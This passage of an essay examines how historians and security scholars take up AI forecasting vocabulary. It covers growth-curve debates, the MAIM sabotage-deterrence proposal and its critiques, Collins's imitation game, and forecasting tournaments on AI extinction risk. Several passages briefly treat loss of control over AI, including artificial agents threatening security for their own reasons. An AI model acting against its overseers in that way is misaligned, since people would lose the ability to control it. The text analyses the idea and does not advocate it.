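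The potato is another example. Population data after 1500 are better than earlier data and show clear acceleration, but potatoes and maize had just reached Europe, Africa and Asia from the Americas. Garfinkel called this a "flukey one-off event" that may hide the underlying trend. Defenders of the smooth curve can reply that ships good enough to bring back potatoes were themselves a product of growth, which Garfinkel also admits.

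Christiano's best reply to explanations with many causes was that if seven things changed at about the same time, a historian has to say why they changed together, since independent changes should have made the total rise smoothly. Garfinkel said that they did seem to change within a few centuries and that historians' explanations of why were never fully satisfying. He still thought those explanations deserved at least as much weight as a preference for simple models. Neither persuaded the other, because they disagreed about what counts as evidence and so, in Galison's terms, shared a lexicon but not a syntax.

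Historians could use two of Roodman's points. The first is that no data could disprove a claim that growth "tended" to rise with output unless the writer says how large or how regular the exceptions may be. Historians who say that growth came in bursts face the same problem. The second is that bursts do not rule out an explosion. Robin Hanson, who described the past as a series of abrupt transitions in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, had earlier extrapolated from them to a future economy that doubles in days or weeks.

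Roodman also conceded that it is quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and wrote that "the data are so bad" that we may learn no more from advanced mathematics than from verbal argument. Karnofsky, who had used the accelerating curve in a series of essays arguing that this may be the most important century ever, qualified his use of it in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*. He called the past data a reasonable though ambiguous fit, and discussed how his argument would change if the curve were wrong.

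None of these models includes what the change was like for the people who lived through it. For decades during Britain's industrial revolution, wages lagged well behind output, which economic historians call Engels' pause. A weaver who lost his trade in 1820 could have spent his whole working life in those decades. People who ask whether AI will "be like the industrial revolution" usually want to know what living through it would be like at least as much as they want to know about growth rates, and historians have plenty of evidence about how people experienced the earlier change.

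### Historians who worked with programmers

Few historians work directly with AI forecasters. The closest available test is digital history, where historians and computer specialists build tools and databases together. Kemman studied this field, doing much of his fieldwork at C2DH, a research centre in Luxembourg. According to C2DH's summary, *Digital History as Trading Zones*, he collected 173 online questionnaire responses, interviewed 37 people and observed colleagues at the University of Luxembourg. He also ran a topic model, a program that groups texts by the words they share, on a decade of blog posts by 73 historians.

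Kemman found that the computer specialists usually had the upper hand, even though most participants came from the humanities, humanities scholars led most of the projects, and about two-thirds of the projects were based in humanities buildings. This was because the historians didn't understand the specialists' work well enough to direct it. They could not tell whether a request was easy or impossible, or how long it would take. Programmers misread their requests, and the tools often came too late or did not suit the historians' research.

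The available data also steered the work. One interviewee pointed out that because the Leeuwarden newspaper had been digitised unusually well, many studies cited it and ignored other newspapers. Another said that nobody with a choice would use their project's sources. Funders had influence too. A professor who worked on the philosophy of history believed that only proposals about digitisation could win a grant.

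Historians resisted by detaching their own research from the project, and seldom by refusing to take part. They took what was useful from the shared data, went back to paper archives for the rest, and wrote the kind of thesis that history departments reward. The computer researchers detached their work too. One gave up on a project's messy historical records and used a ready-made dataset, and a history professor then complained that the work no longer had a real historical question. Detachment protected careers on both sides if a tool was late or failed, but it left them with less to exchange.

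Senior historians, whom Kemman calls brokers, held these projects together. They learned enough about the technology to translate between the two sides, won the grants, and let junior colleagues detach when necessary. Some projects had planned to give this job to a junior coordinator, but it usually fell to a professor because it required the power to settle disputes. Kemman concludes that brokers needed power before they started and did not gain it by brokering. The brokers deliberately pushed their projects away from the subversive kind of trading zone and towards the fractionated kind. Outside the projects, historians mostly kept their old methods and adopted digital ones only where these suited their existing habits.

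Kemman had a stake in the subject as the first doctoral student of the professor who led digital history at Luxembourg. He acknowledges that his results lean towards the historians' point of view. He also chose projects that included historians, so the study can't show what happens when a project leaves them out.

His finding about ignorance probably also applies to AI forecasting, where most historians cannot check a model like Roodman's and most forecasters cannot judge whether a census from Augustus's reign counted women and children. The bias towards data already in digital form should carry over too, since a growth model needs a number for every date and modellers will use the most readily available one.

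The debate lacks brokers who are historians. Roodman, Hanson and Garfinkel brought history into the debate over long-run growth, and none of them is a historian. Kemman's brokers came from history and tended to protect it, whereas economists and forecasters in that role will naturally bring over what forecasting can use. A historian of technology with a research budget and a couple of forecasters on staff would have more influence than one who writes an excellent critical essay.

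### Partners or suppliers?

On this evidence, historians mostly supply raw material, but they do gain something from the exchange. Forecasters read work on ancient population and early farming that few people outside those specialities would otherwise have read, and governments take an interest in forecasters' conclusions. Roodman's demand for claims that data could contradict would improve a good deal of writing about revolutions and turning points. Comparing regions on one scale also raises questions that a specialist in one region might never ask.

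Historians mainly lose the freedom to say that nobody knows. The essay on Book and Sword argues that the evidence is too thin for any history of world population before 1900. That is a respectable position for a historian, but a model cannot use it, and the forecaster will probably go back to the 1978 atlas. A historian who instead offers a range, with reasons, can at least keep readers from mistaking a guess for a measurement, though other people will copy the range without the reasons.

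Historians easily pass the first test, because they can decline the vocabulary without losing much. Their departments reward archival research and books, and even the historians inside Kemman's projects could pursue their own aims. But by declining, they lose a say in how others use the past.

Some historical findings do reach the forecasters. Garfinkel's checking led Karnofsky to publicly qualify a central argument, and Roodman now gives more weight to growth in bursts. But the historians and archaeologists whose work informed those corrections did not take part in the discussion. The forecasters learned from their publications, much as they would from a dataset.

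The disciplines have stayed distinct. Nobody would mistake Roodman's paper for a historian's, and DeLong's borrowing of "singularity" leaves his argument a historical one.

Historians do badly on the fourth test. Forecasters chose to ask whether growth will accelerate and to measure it by world output. A historian of the industrial revolution would be as likely to ask who decided how the machines were used, or how long workers waited for a share of the gains. Even if Roodman's model were right about the growth rate in every century, a government could learn nothing from it about either question.

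## What do security scholars gain and lose by adopting the vocabulary?

Security scholars who join the AI debate find much of their own language already in use. People who have never studied war talk about an AI *race*, *deterrence* and the *proliferation* of AI chips. Security scholars, in turn, now write about AGI and superintelligence. But people can borrow a word from another field without the reasoning that made it useful. This matters for the best-known mixture of the two vocabularies, a plan to manage superintelligence roughly as governments manage nuclear weapons.

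### Words that crossed in both directions

AI researchers and arms-control specialists were working together before most governments were discussing superintelligence. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) describes how AI researchers helped start United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, and how 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter on the subject. Belfield explains their influence with the idea of an epistemic community, which international relations scholars had used to describe the nuclear scientists and strategists behind the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

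The *offence–defence balance* also came from security studies, where it means how easy it is to attack compared with defending. Robert Jervis made it central to a 1978 article on the security dilemma, in which one state's preparations to defend itself frighten others into arming. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies the phrase to a different decision, whether to let a technology spread. It argues that everyone should have a technology that favours defenders, but that governments should restrict one that favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe.

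As a result, two people can give opposite answers without disagreeing. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors on that paper call AI "often offense dominant" because an attacker needs only one flaw in a water system's software, while the defenders have to fix every flaw. The political scientist James Fearon guesses that AI would favour the defence in conventional war, because attackers have to cross open ground. His essay is in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025).

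The opposite happened with *decisive strategic advantage*. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term for a lead big enough for a project to achieve complete world domination. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* gives it a military meaning: a state has such an advantage if it can disable every other state's nuclear weapons at once without suffering unacceptable damage from retaliation. Strategists have studied that possibility since the early Cold War. This definition is useful because it turns a vague phrase about domination into a claim about submarines and missile launchers that specialists can dispute.

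### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They begin with what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the work of designing their successors. Suppose a company made 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that worked 100 times as fast as a person. Even if progress sped up only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year.

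A state that managed this first might gain weapons nobody could match, or it might lose control of its AI. Rivals would see either outcome as a threat to their survival, so Hendrycks and his co-authors expect them to sabotage the project before it finishes. Their escalation ladder starts with spying, then moves to covert damage to training runs, open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities.

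They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after being attacked. They think MAIM already exists, because data centres are easy targets and would take three to five times as long to build underground. To keep it stable, they want states to make the ladder clear to each other, build large data centres far from cities, allow inspections and agree not to fortify their projects. The ban on fortification copies the 1972 treaty, under which both superpowers deliberately stayed vulnerable.

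Under MAD, however, a leader who isn't sure what the enemy is doing can wait, because enough weapons will survive to strike back, whereas a leader who waits under MAIM may lose the chance to act. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that MAIM relies on pre-emption rather than retaliation, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They call the parallel with MAD "pedagogical". But the parallel also makes MAIM sound stable, even though much of MAD's stability comes from leaders being able to wait.

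The best defence of MAIM is that critics blame it for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. If states will be tempted to attack each other's data centres anyway, agreed warnings and inspections would probably be better than leaving that temptation unmanaged.

### Does AI supply what nuclear deterrence needs?

The literature on nuclear strategy is a good place to start. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that nothing else in strategic studies is quite as rich on mutual vulnerability and escalation, and recommends it to people thinking about AI, provided they read it carefully. In the nuclear model, deterrence requires a threshold that rivals can observe, a threat they believe and stakes they understand.

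In September 1949 an American aircraft collected radioactive debris from the first Soviet bomb test, and within weeks the US government knew its monopoly had ended. Progress in AI leaves no similar physical evidence. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes this its central objection to MAIM, and it was published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks himself edits.

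MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) goes further, testing the plan against seven conditions for deterrence drawn partly from the work of Michael Mazarr, a RAND strategist. Hendrycks suggests fully automated AI research as the threshold, but AI's contribution to research grows gradually, so a state can advance in steps too small to justify an attack. A model built for ordinary programming may also turn out to be good at AI research, and its developers can improve it after training in ways they did not foresee. The plan is also circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they cannot tell when to carry out the threat.

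Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They add that thresholds can be vague. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how devastating, and nobody has yet taken down the American power grid. This example supports vagueness about how a state will respond, but it doesn't help with detection because, unlike a blackout, what a laboratory has automated is visible to few people.

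In the RAND and Pennsylvania volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain another problem with inspections. Military and civilian AI are nearly identical and run throughout the economy, so inspectors would have to see a country's military and industrial secrets to check anything. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" for arms control. *Superintelligence Strategy* offers a possible solution, an AI inspector that examines a site and reports only whether it complies.

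The threat of sabotage is also in doubt. MIRI points out that developers can restart training from a saved copy, and that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games MIRI's analyst had seen, mutual sabotage slowed AI projects but never stopped them, though the analyst admits the sample was small.

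Three RAND scholars, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, raised a more basic objection. A state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as one that suffers sabotage, so why would it stop? A simple formula helps to locate the disagreement. If stopping is worth zero, then racing is worth

(1 − *p*) × *V* − *k* − *p* × *c*

*V* is the value of the prize, *p* is the chance that sabotage destroys the project, *k* is the spending a state would save by stopping, and *c* is any punishment beyond the loss of the project. Nobody has measured any of these, but suppose *V* is 100 and *p* is 0.9. If *k* and *c* are zero, as the RAND objection roughly assumes, racing still has an expected value of 10, so a 90 per cent chance of failure does not deter the state.

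Hendrycks and Khoja rely mainly on *k*, since a state would have to spend heavily to protect its project. MIRI thinks that rivals would need *c*, which means attacking things unrelated to AI, with a much higher risk of war. In either case, the more superintelligence is worth, the more reason rivals have to sabotage a project, but also the harder its builder is to deter. If *V* is 10,000, the other two terms together have to exceed 1,000.

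MIRI acknowledges that leaders may be too cautious to take such a gamble. They may also expect to lose control of the system, which would make *V* negative and give them a reason to stop even without a threat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which cites Jervis's article, similarly argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium.

After Hiroshima, every government understood what a nuclear weapon could do to a city, but nobody knows whether superintelligence would bring permanent dominance or a modest lead. The Lowy Institute's *The Nuclear Fallacy* (2026) treats AGI as a winner-takes-all contest and concludes that deterrence cannot stop the race. Fearon also rejects a central part of the nuclear analogy, but for nearly the opposite reason, since he doubts that there is such a prize.

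### Could an AI lead defeat nuclear weapons?

Fearon points out that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet invading it would be extremely dangerous for any great power. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, where the advantage goes to the side willing to run the greater risk. A state with a huge economy built on AI would therefore still be unable to conquer a nuclear state.

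To change this, AI would have to make possible either a first strike that disarmed the enemy or an almost perfect defence. The strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time, in thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse together. If 1,000 independent steps each had a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the chance of all of them working would be only 37 per cent. Planners would build in spares, but the defender could add decoys or move its forces at random. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled in by lorry.

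Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large enough lead in AI could still make disarming strikes possible. That depends mostly on whether an AI-equipped attacker could design and deploy new weapons faster than its rivals could adapt. On the careers organisation 80,000 Hours' podcast, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued that nuclear deterrence acts as a check on technologically powerful states. According to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of the interview, they think testing, military doctrine and bureaucracy would slow the attacker even if AI itself advanced quickly.

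Fearon makes the stronger case on disarming strikes, because several of the countermeasures are cheap. He is less sure about conventional war. An AI that removed every enemy intrusion from its owner's networks and disabled the enemy's networks could greatly help an attack, at least for a while. He also admits that his argument would fail if AI could control people's minds.

He also criticizes the word "superintelligence". He thinks that "vastly exceeds human capabilities" is more a placeholder than a definition, and that if people can credit a machine with any power, no policy could protect against it. He calls this "Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He suggests starting with what a superintelligence could *not* do. Yet he uses "AGI" for everything from current language models to superintelligence, so that his argument will answer claims about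 all of them. His essay shows how a scholar can use a borrowed word without accepting the conclusions that usually come with it.

Even if Fearon is right, leaders may not believe him. Mueller argues in the same volume that stability depends on what decision-makers expect AI to do, so fear of a rival's nonexistent weapon could start a war. He advises a state that leads in AI not to oversell the technology's military potential, and notes that companies looking for investors have strong reasons to oversell it. On this view, a strategist who warns about "decisive strategic advantage" may add to the danger of war.

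### Ding's marathon

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks both sides of this argument pay too much attention to who gets there first. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have uses in almost every industry. In Wang's interview, *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, he argues that the countries that led past industrial revolutions were the ones that spread new technologies through their whole economies, not necessarily those with a monopoly on the best inventions. Spreading a technology depended on institutions that trained enough people to use it. Before the First World War, for instance, Germany was ahead in chemicals, but America spread machine-made, standardised parts through many industries.

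In *China vs. USA* (2026), a reposted newspaper interview, Ding describes competition over AI as a "diffusion marathon" that will last for decades. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) uses almost the same phrase, and criticises American security circles for treating the contest as a sprint to AGI that will end within a few years. *Diffusion* and *general-purpose technology* are terms from economics and the study of innovation. Ding keeps the word "race" but changes what counts as winning.

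The main weakness of Ding's argument is that AI may not follow the pattern of earlier technologies. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but people have still done most of the inventing. If AI automates AI research, Hendrycks and Khoja could be right that a country would leap ahead before diffusion mattered. Ding's evidence also comes from only a few industrial revolutions, a problem he shares with forecasters who extrapolate from economic history. But his argument would be strong if American and Chinese systems stayed only months apart, because being first would then be worth little.

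Other security scholars have offered alternatives to a sprint. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that accidents are normal in complex systems, and argues that a country that lost the sprint could still come out ahead if it coped better with accidents and misuse.

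The advice changes with the vocabulary:

| Main idea | What decides the outcome | Advice to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive strategic advantage | Who gets superintelligence first | Start a "Manhattan Project" and win |
| MAIM (*Superintelligence Strategy*) | Whether rivals can disable each other's projects | Prepare sabotage, leave data centres exposed, negotiate inspections |
| The nuclear revolution (Fearon) | Whether a nuclear state can still strike back | Protect the ability to retaliate, and worry more about terrorists |
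| Riding out AGI (Frelinger and Mueller) | Whether the country avoids disaster on the way | Make the AI industry resilient and keep options open |
| Diffusion (RAND) | How widely the economy uses AI | Adopt a national strategy for spreading AI |

Much of the disagreement in the table is not about how capable AI will become. Fearon says his argument does not depend critically on when superintelligence arrives, and Frelinger and Mueller designed their strategy for any pace of progress. Better forecasts of AGI would therefore not be enough for a government to decide which row to choose.

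### What drops out of view

The diagram of possible outcomes in *Superintelligence Strategy* has two players, the United States and China, and treats each as a single actor. It leaves out domestic politics, though private companies build America's most advanced AI and may resist expensive security measures. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by an American company, or might be content to let the Americans build it first and then copy them. He also finds it remarkable that people who predict breathtaking technological change so often assume hostility between the two countries will stay the same.

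A diagram with two players also leaves out allies and third countries. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves mention that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Mueller thinks a joint project with allies might reassure China even if it were left out, as long as it expected the allies to restrain Washington.

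Security scholars have long studied misperception, and Jervis wrote a classic book about it. The concept has carried over into the AI debate better than domestic politics or alliances have. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite research which found that Chinese military researchers consistently treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. An American who knew how little the company had to do with the Pentagon could easily miss how threatening its achievements looked from Beijing.

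The most serious omission may be the study of how an issue comes to be treated as a security threat. In the 1990s Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and their colleagues called this process securitisation. In their account, somebody with authority declares that something faces an "existential threat", an audience accepts the claim, and governments can then take measures that would normally be unacceptable. Bostrom treats an existential risk as a fact about the world that people can estimate, whereas scholars of securitisation treat an existential threat as a claim, and study who makes it and what it permits.

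By that standard, *Superintelligence Strategy* makes a classic securitising move when it states that superintelligence is "inescapably a matter of national security". Hendrycks and Khoja make another when they argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war. A scholar of securitisation could think the danger is real and still want to know who would gain the authority to bomb a data centre. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's security centre CISAC, warns that careless comparisons with nuclear attack could repeat the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the worst dangers of the nuclear arms race. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also argues that the race framework has taken hold in Washington and could make conflict more likely.

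Security scholars still know all of these subjects, but an official who reads one paper on superintelligence is more likely to find a two-player game in it than a study of alliances.

### What the field gains

The clearest gain is early attention to dangers that security studies had few words for. In his essay, Fearon discusses a RAND list of five security problems that AGI could cause. He has views on four of them, including new weapons, shifts in the balance of power and terrorists with biological weapons, but says he has no considered view on the fifth, artificial agents that threaten security for reasons of their own. Deterrence theory is about adversaries with governments and cities to lose, so it doesn't cover an uncontrolled AI system. Without the vocabulary of *alignment* and loss of control, the problem might not have been on the list.

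The speed of AI progress has also become a strategic question. In the same volume, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when states cannot judge each other's progress, so reaching AGI faster and more openly might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety. He adds that past arms-control agreements took years of research and negotiation, which is a good argument for starting that work before anyone knows whether the forecasts are right.

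Borrowed ideas can also improve security scholars' theories. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage to destroy them as states. The standard tool in international relations is the costly signal, an action that a state would be unlikely to take unless it meant what it said. Scholars who model these signals usually assume that a state's underlying intentions stay the same while others try to work them out. But a country that sincerely rejects domination today might change its mind, or have a new president, once domination became easy. Patell and Guest show formally that this possibility can make an otherwise convincing signal fail.

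They also explain why ordinary promises would be too weak to reassure rivals. Breaking a public promise does some damage to a government's reputation, but the gains from total dominance could be far larger, and voters might not punish a leader for deceiving a foreign rival. Reassurance becomes more realistic if rivals doubt that such dominance is possible, so Fearon's scepticism would help to keep the peace if foreign governments shared it.

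Mazarr has used the exchange between forecasters and security scholars in both directions. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr takes the forecasters' worry seriously and proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *AI as Strategist* (Mazarr 2026) sets out four hypotheses about how AI agents would act as strategists, starting from an internet forum built for such agents.

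### Applying the four tests

A security scholar can decline the vocabulary without much harm to their career, as Ding has. His book won awards, and his written testimony to the US Senate's intelligence committee drew on his work comparing AI with electricity (Ding 2023). Fearon's dissent appeared in a volume from a RAND centre whose donors include Open Philanthropy. But both are established scholars, and a doctoral student looking for a first post might find it harder to decline the vocabulary.

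Security studies has also contributed a great deal to the AI debate, but its terms arrived before most of the rules for using them. MAIM uses the language of nuclear deterrence without its central mechanism, the ability to retaliate, whereas economists had brought their equations into the debate along with their terms. Critics then applied the missing rules to MAIM, and some of these critics came from the AI side. MIRI, the organisation Yudkowsky founded, judged the plan by conditions taken partly from a RAND strategist. Wildeford, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, also comes from AI policy, and his objections, as Hendrycks and Khoja report them, concern retaliation and the difficulty of identifying an attacker.

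The disciplines remain easy to tell apart. Even with the names removed, a reader could distinguish Fearon's essay from Hendrycks's paper, because Fearon starts from what states have done under the nuclear threat and Hendrycks starts from what AI might soon do. Researchers like Patell and Guest work between the two disciplines, at AI policy institutes.

Security scholars who adopt the vocabulary only partly control the questions they are asked. RAND and the University of Pennsylvania asked their authors about the "AGI race" but let them define both terms, and several used that freedom to dispute the premise. Ding has less control than his success suggests. He has argued for years that reaching a milestone first is the wrong thing to watch, but when he explained this on a Good Authority podcast in December 2025, it was titled *Who will win the AI race?*

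## Can the exchange be made more equal?

Ding's case suggests that a scholar can win a large audience and still have to answer other people's questions. Scholars could try to make the exchange more equal by learning each other's languages, working in each other's laboratories, arguing under agreed rules, or settling on common definitions and standards of evidence. Researchers have tried most of these, though often in fields far from AI.

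### The sociologist who passed as a physicist

Harry Collins used himself to test how far someone can get by learning another field's language. In the mid-2000s a gravitational-wave physicist put seven technical questions to him and to a real specialist, and both answered in writing. Nine other specialists read the answers, knowing that Collins had written one set. *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) reports that seven could not tell which writer was Collins and two picked him as the physicist. According to the news report *Faking it for physicists* (2006), he concluded that peer reviewers and science journalists could acquire the same kind of expertise.

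The rules of the test helped Collins. He and Evans explain that they banned mathematical questions, left out personal ones (such as who had supervised a candidate's doctorate), and edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. But the test was not easy, and Evans failed it. According to Plaisance and Kennedy (2014), in *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise*, Evans knew a lot about the subject but had not spent time among the physicists, as Collins had for years.

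In 2015, when Collins had been going to only about one physics meeting a year, he tried again with a more elaborate design. This time there were eight questions, and markers gave each answer 1 to 4 points, for a maximum of 32. Three kinds of people answered besides Collins, and several kinds marked the answers.

| Who answered | Marked by 4 specialists | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by 2 other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
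|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |
| 3 physicists from neighbouring fields | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |

The specialists rated Collins close to their own colleagues, but rated astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department far below him and barely above the social scientists. The groups were very small, so a difference of a point or two means nothing, but the gap between 25 and 19 is harder to dismiss.

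The scores from the other social scientists matter more for AI. They gave everybody scores between 17 and 20, so they could not tell a specialist from a sociologist. An official who has never worked with machine-learning researchers may also be unable to tell a fluent amateur from an expert.

Collins gave himself the highest mark, and he looked into why. One question was about what a planned detector would gain from being underground. He thought the main benefit was escaping tiny changes in gravity caused by moving air, and he marked the physicists down for saying otherwise. His answer had been right ten years earlier, but physicists had since concluded that small ripples in the ground mattered more. A fluent outsider who stops talking to the specialists can therefore be out of date without noticing. AI changes much faster than gravitational-wave physics did, so an economist who learned about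 AI in 2023 and then went back to other work would be in a worse position than Collins.

Collins had also lost track of whom the physicists took seriously. In 1996 Joe Weber, whose early claims to have detected gravitational waves caused a long controversy, published a paper claiming new support for them. Collins asked around and found that nobody else had read it, because Weber's credibility had fallen so low. To an outsider the paper looks like a great discovery. In the same way, a historian can learn what *takeoff* means and still not know which forecasts AI researchers ignore.

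### Could a machine-learning researcher pass as an economist?

Nobody appears to have run such a test on the parties to the AI debate. A useful version could copy the 2015 design. A machine-learning researcher who had spent years talking to economists would answer questions set by a labour economist. So would several economists and some machine-learning researchers without that experience. Other labour economists would mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. The questions would need judgement but no algebra. One might ask why wages in a trade could rise after machines took over half of its tasks.

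For the historian's version, the examiner could give the candidate a factory owner's report on weavers' wages from the 1820s and ask what it can and cannot show. This would be harder than Collins's test in one respect, because reading a source critically is part of a historian's work, whereas Collins never had to build a detector. A machine-learning researcher who passed would therefore have shown a little of the historian's skill as well as fluency.

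Collins could answer in writing without anyone suspecting that a machine had helped him. A chatbot can now write plausible answers to any of these questions, so candidates would have to take the test under supervision or talk to the examiner.

The test would be most informative if it ran in both directions, with economists also posing as machine-learning researchers. If the economists did much better, that would be direct evidence that they do most of the learning and that machine-learning researchers learn little from them in return. I expect they would, because economists who write about AI have to follow the technical talk, while a machine-learning researcher can have a good career without knowing how economists argue about wages. Training more machine-learning researchers to talk to economists would improve their results on the test. It would not by itself change who sets the questions,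 since a researcher can understand an economist's objection and go on measuring the same things.

Few people could spend nearly a decade learning through deep immersion, as Collins did. But less immersion is often enough for a particular purpose, as Michael Gorman, who helped devise the typology, found in a laboratory.

### Scholars in laboratories

*Integrating Ethicists and Social Scientists into Cutting Edge Research and Technological Development* (Gorman, Calleja-López and colleagues, 2013) describes humanists and social scientists who joined scientific teams. Shannon Conley, a political scientist, spent three months in a genetics laboratory in Vancouver. The staff feared that she had come to dig up dirt on them or to tell them how to behave. She won them over by learning to do a polymerase chain reaction, the standard method of copying DNA. Her mentor photographed one of her results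 as a model for others, and she later taught the method to a doctoral student elsewhere.

Members of the laboratory had been sampling and analysing each other's blood for research, with only an unspoken understanding of the terms. After Conley asked about this, they wrote explicit rules. A discussion she led also prompted the director to have everyone write a plain account of their research for a newsletter to patients. In another laboratory, Erik Fisher's questions about how an engineer made decisions led the engineer to replace a key compound. The replacement raised the yield and fouled the instruments less.

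In both cases the stronger side did gain something from the weaker one, but the scientists had already chosen the research topic. Gorman had more influence over the topic in another project, because he supervised a master's student jointly with a materials scientist named Groves. Groves suggested that the student start with a chart of global problems and look for one their small team could help with. They settled on heart disease, and the student tested materials for a device that might one day hold a blood cell still while researchers modelled how it deforms. The work led to a small discovery about depositing metal oxides and to a patent application. Groves told Gorman that he would not have stuck with such a difficult problem without the social goal.

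The difference between Conley and Gorman probably has more to do with position than expertise. She was a visitor, and he was a supervisor who was there when the project began. Embedding scholars changes who sets the questions only if the scholars arrive with some authority before the team has settled those questions.

All this evidence comes from people who did the embedding, and placements that went badly are less likely to end up in a book chapter. Gorman and colleagues present the benefits as hypotheses and warn that people tend to recall such episodes in ways that put themselves in the best light. They suggest that embedded scholars keep comparable diaries and that someone interview both sides about the same incidents.

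Embedded scholars may also have different aims. In *Mapping the Integrative Field*, Fisher, O'Rourke and colleagues (2015) distinguish efforts that help a technical team achieve its own aims from efforts to make the team reconsider how it works, which can be disruptive. An AI company has obvious reasons to welcome scholars who do the first kind of work. OpenAI's economists, who chose the occupations for its GDPval test, are perhaps the best example in AI so far. A historian who kept asking whether the company was measuring the right thing would be less welcome.

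Because the American government funded nanotechnology research, it could insist that the research include work on ethical and social concerns. A 2003 law called for this and authorised two large centres for the purpose. Governments fund little of the work on the most advanced AI models, so they would need another way to bring critics into it.

### Does structured disagreement change anyone's mind?

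The Forecasting Research Institute tried a different approach in the summer of 2022. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, about half superforecasters and half specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They forecast alone and then in teams, exchanged arguments for months, and could win money for persuading others as well as for accuracy. The organisers defined catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100.

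| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.4% | 3% |

The groups disagreed most about AI, and the debate hardly brought their views closer. This puzzled the Institute, because the participants had strong incentives to learn from each other.

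In April and May 2023 it tried again with an adversarial collaboration, in which 22 people who disagreed about AI in particular worked together to find out why. The median forecast of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent in the "concerned" group, who were all specialists, and rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent in the "sceptical" group, who were mostly superforecasters. The concerned group's median was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end.

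The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The Institute's summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, reports that one of the best they found would be expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap. Reading more of the other side's arguments also did little to close it, so ignorance of them can't have been the main cause of the disagreement. Rosenberg (2025) published the study in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration*.

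The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the Institute asked for the chance that, within 1,000 years, AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics' median was 30 per cent and the concerned group's was 40. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) made this its main lesson from the Institute's work. The question covered both a longer period and more kinds of harm, so we cannot tell which change brought the groups together. But someone who knew only the forecasts for 2100 would have assumed the sceptics thought AI harmless, when they mostly thought it would be slow.

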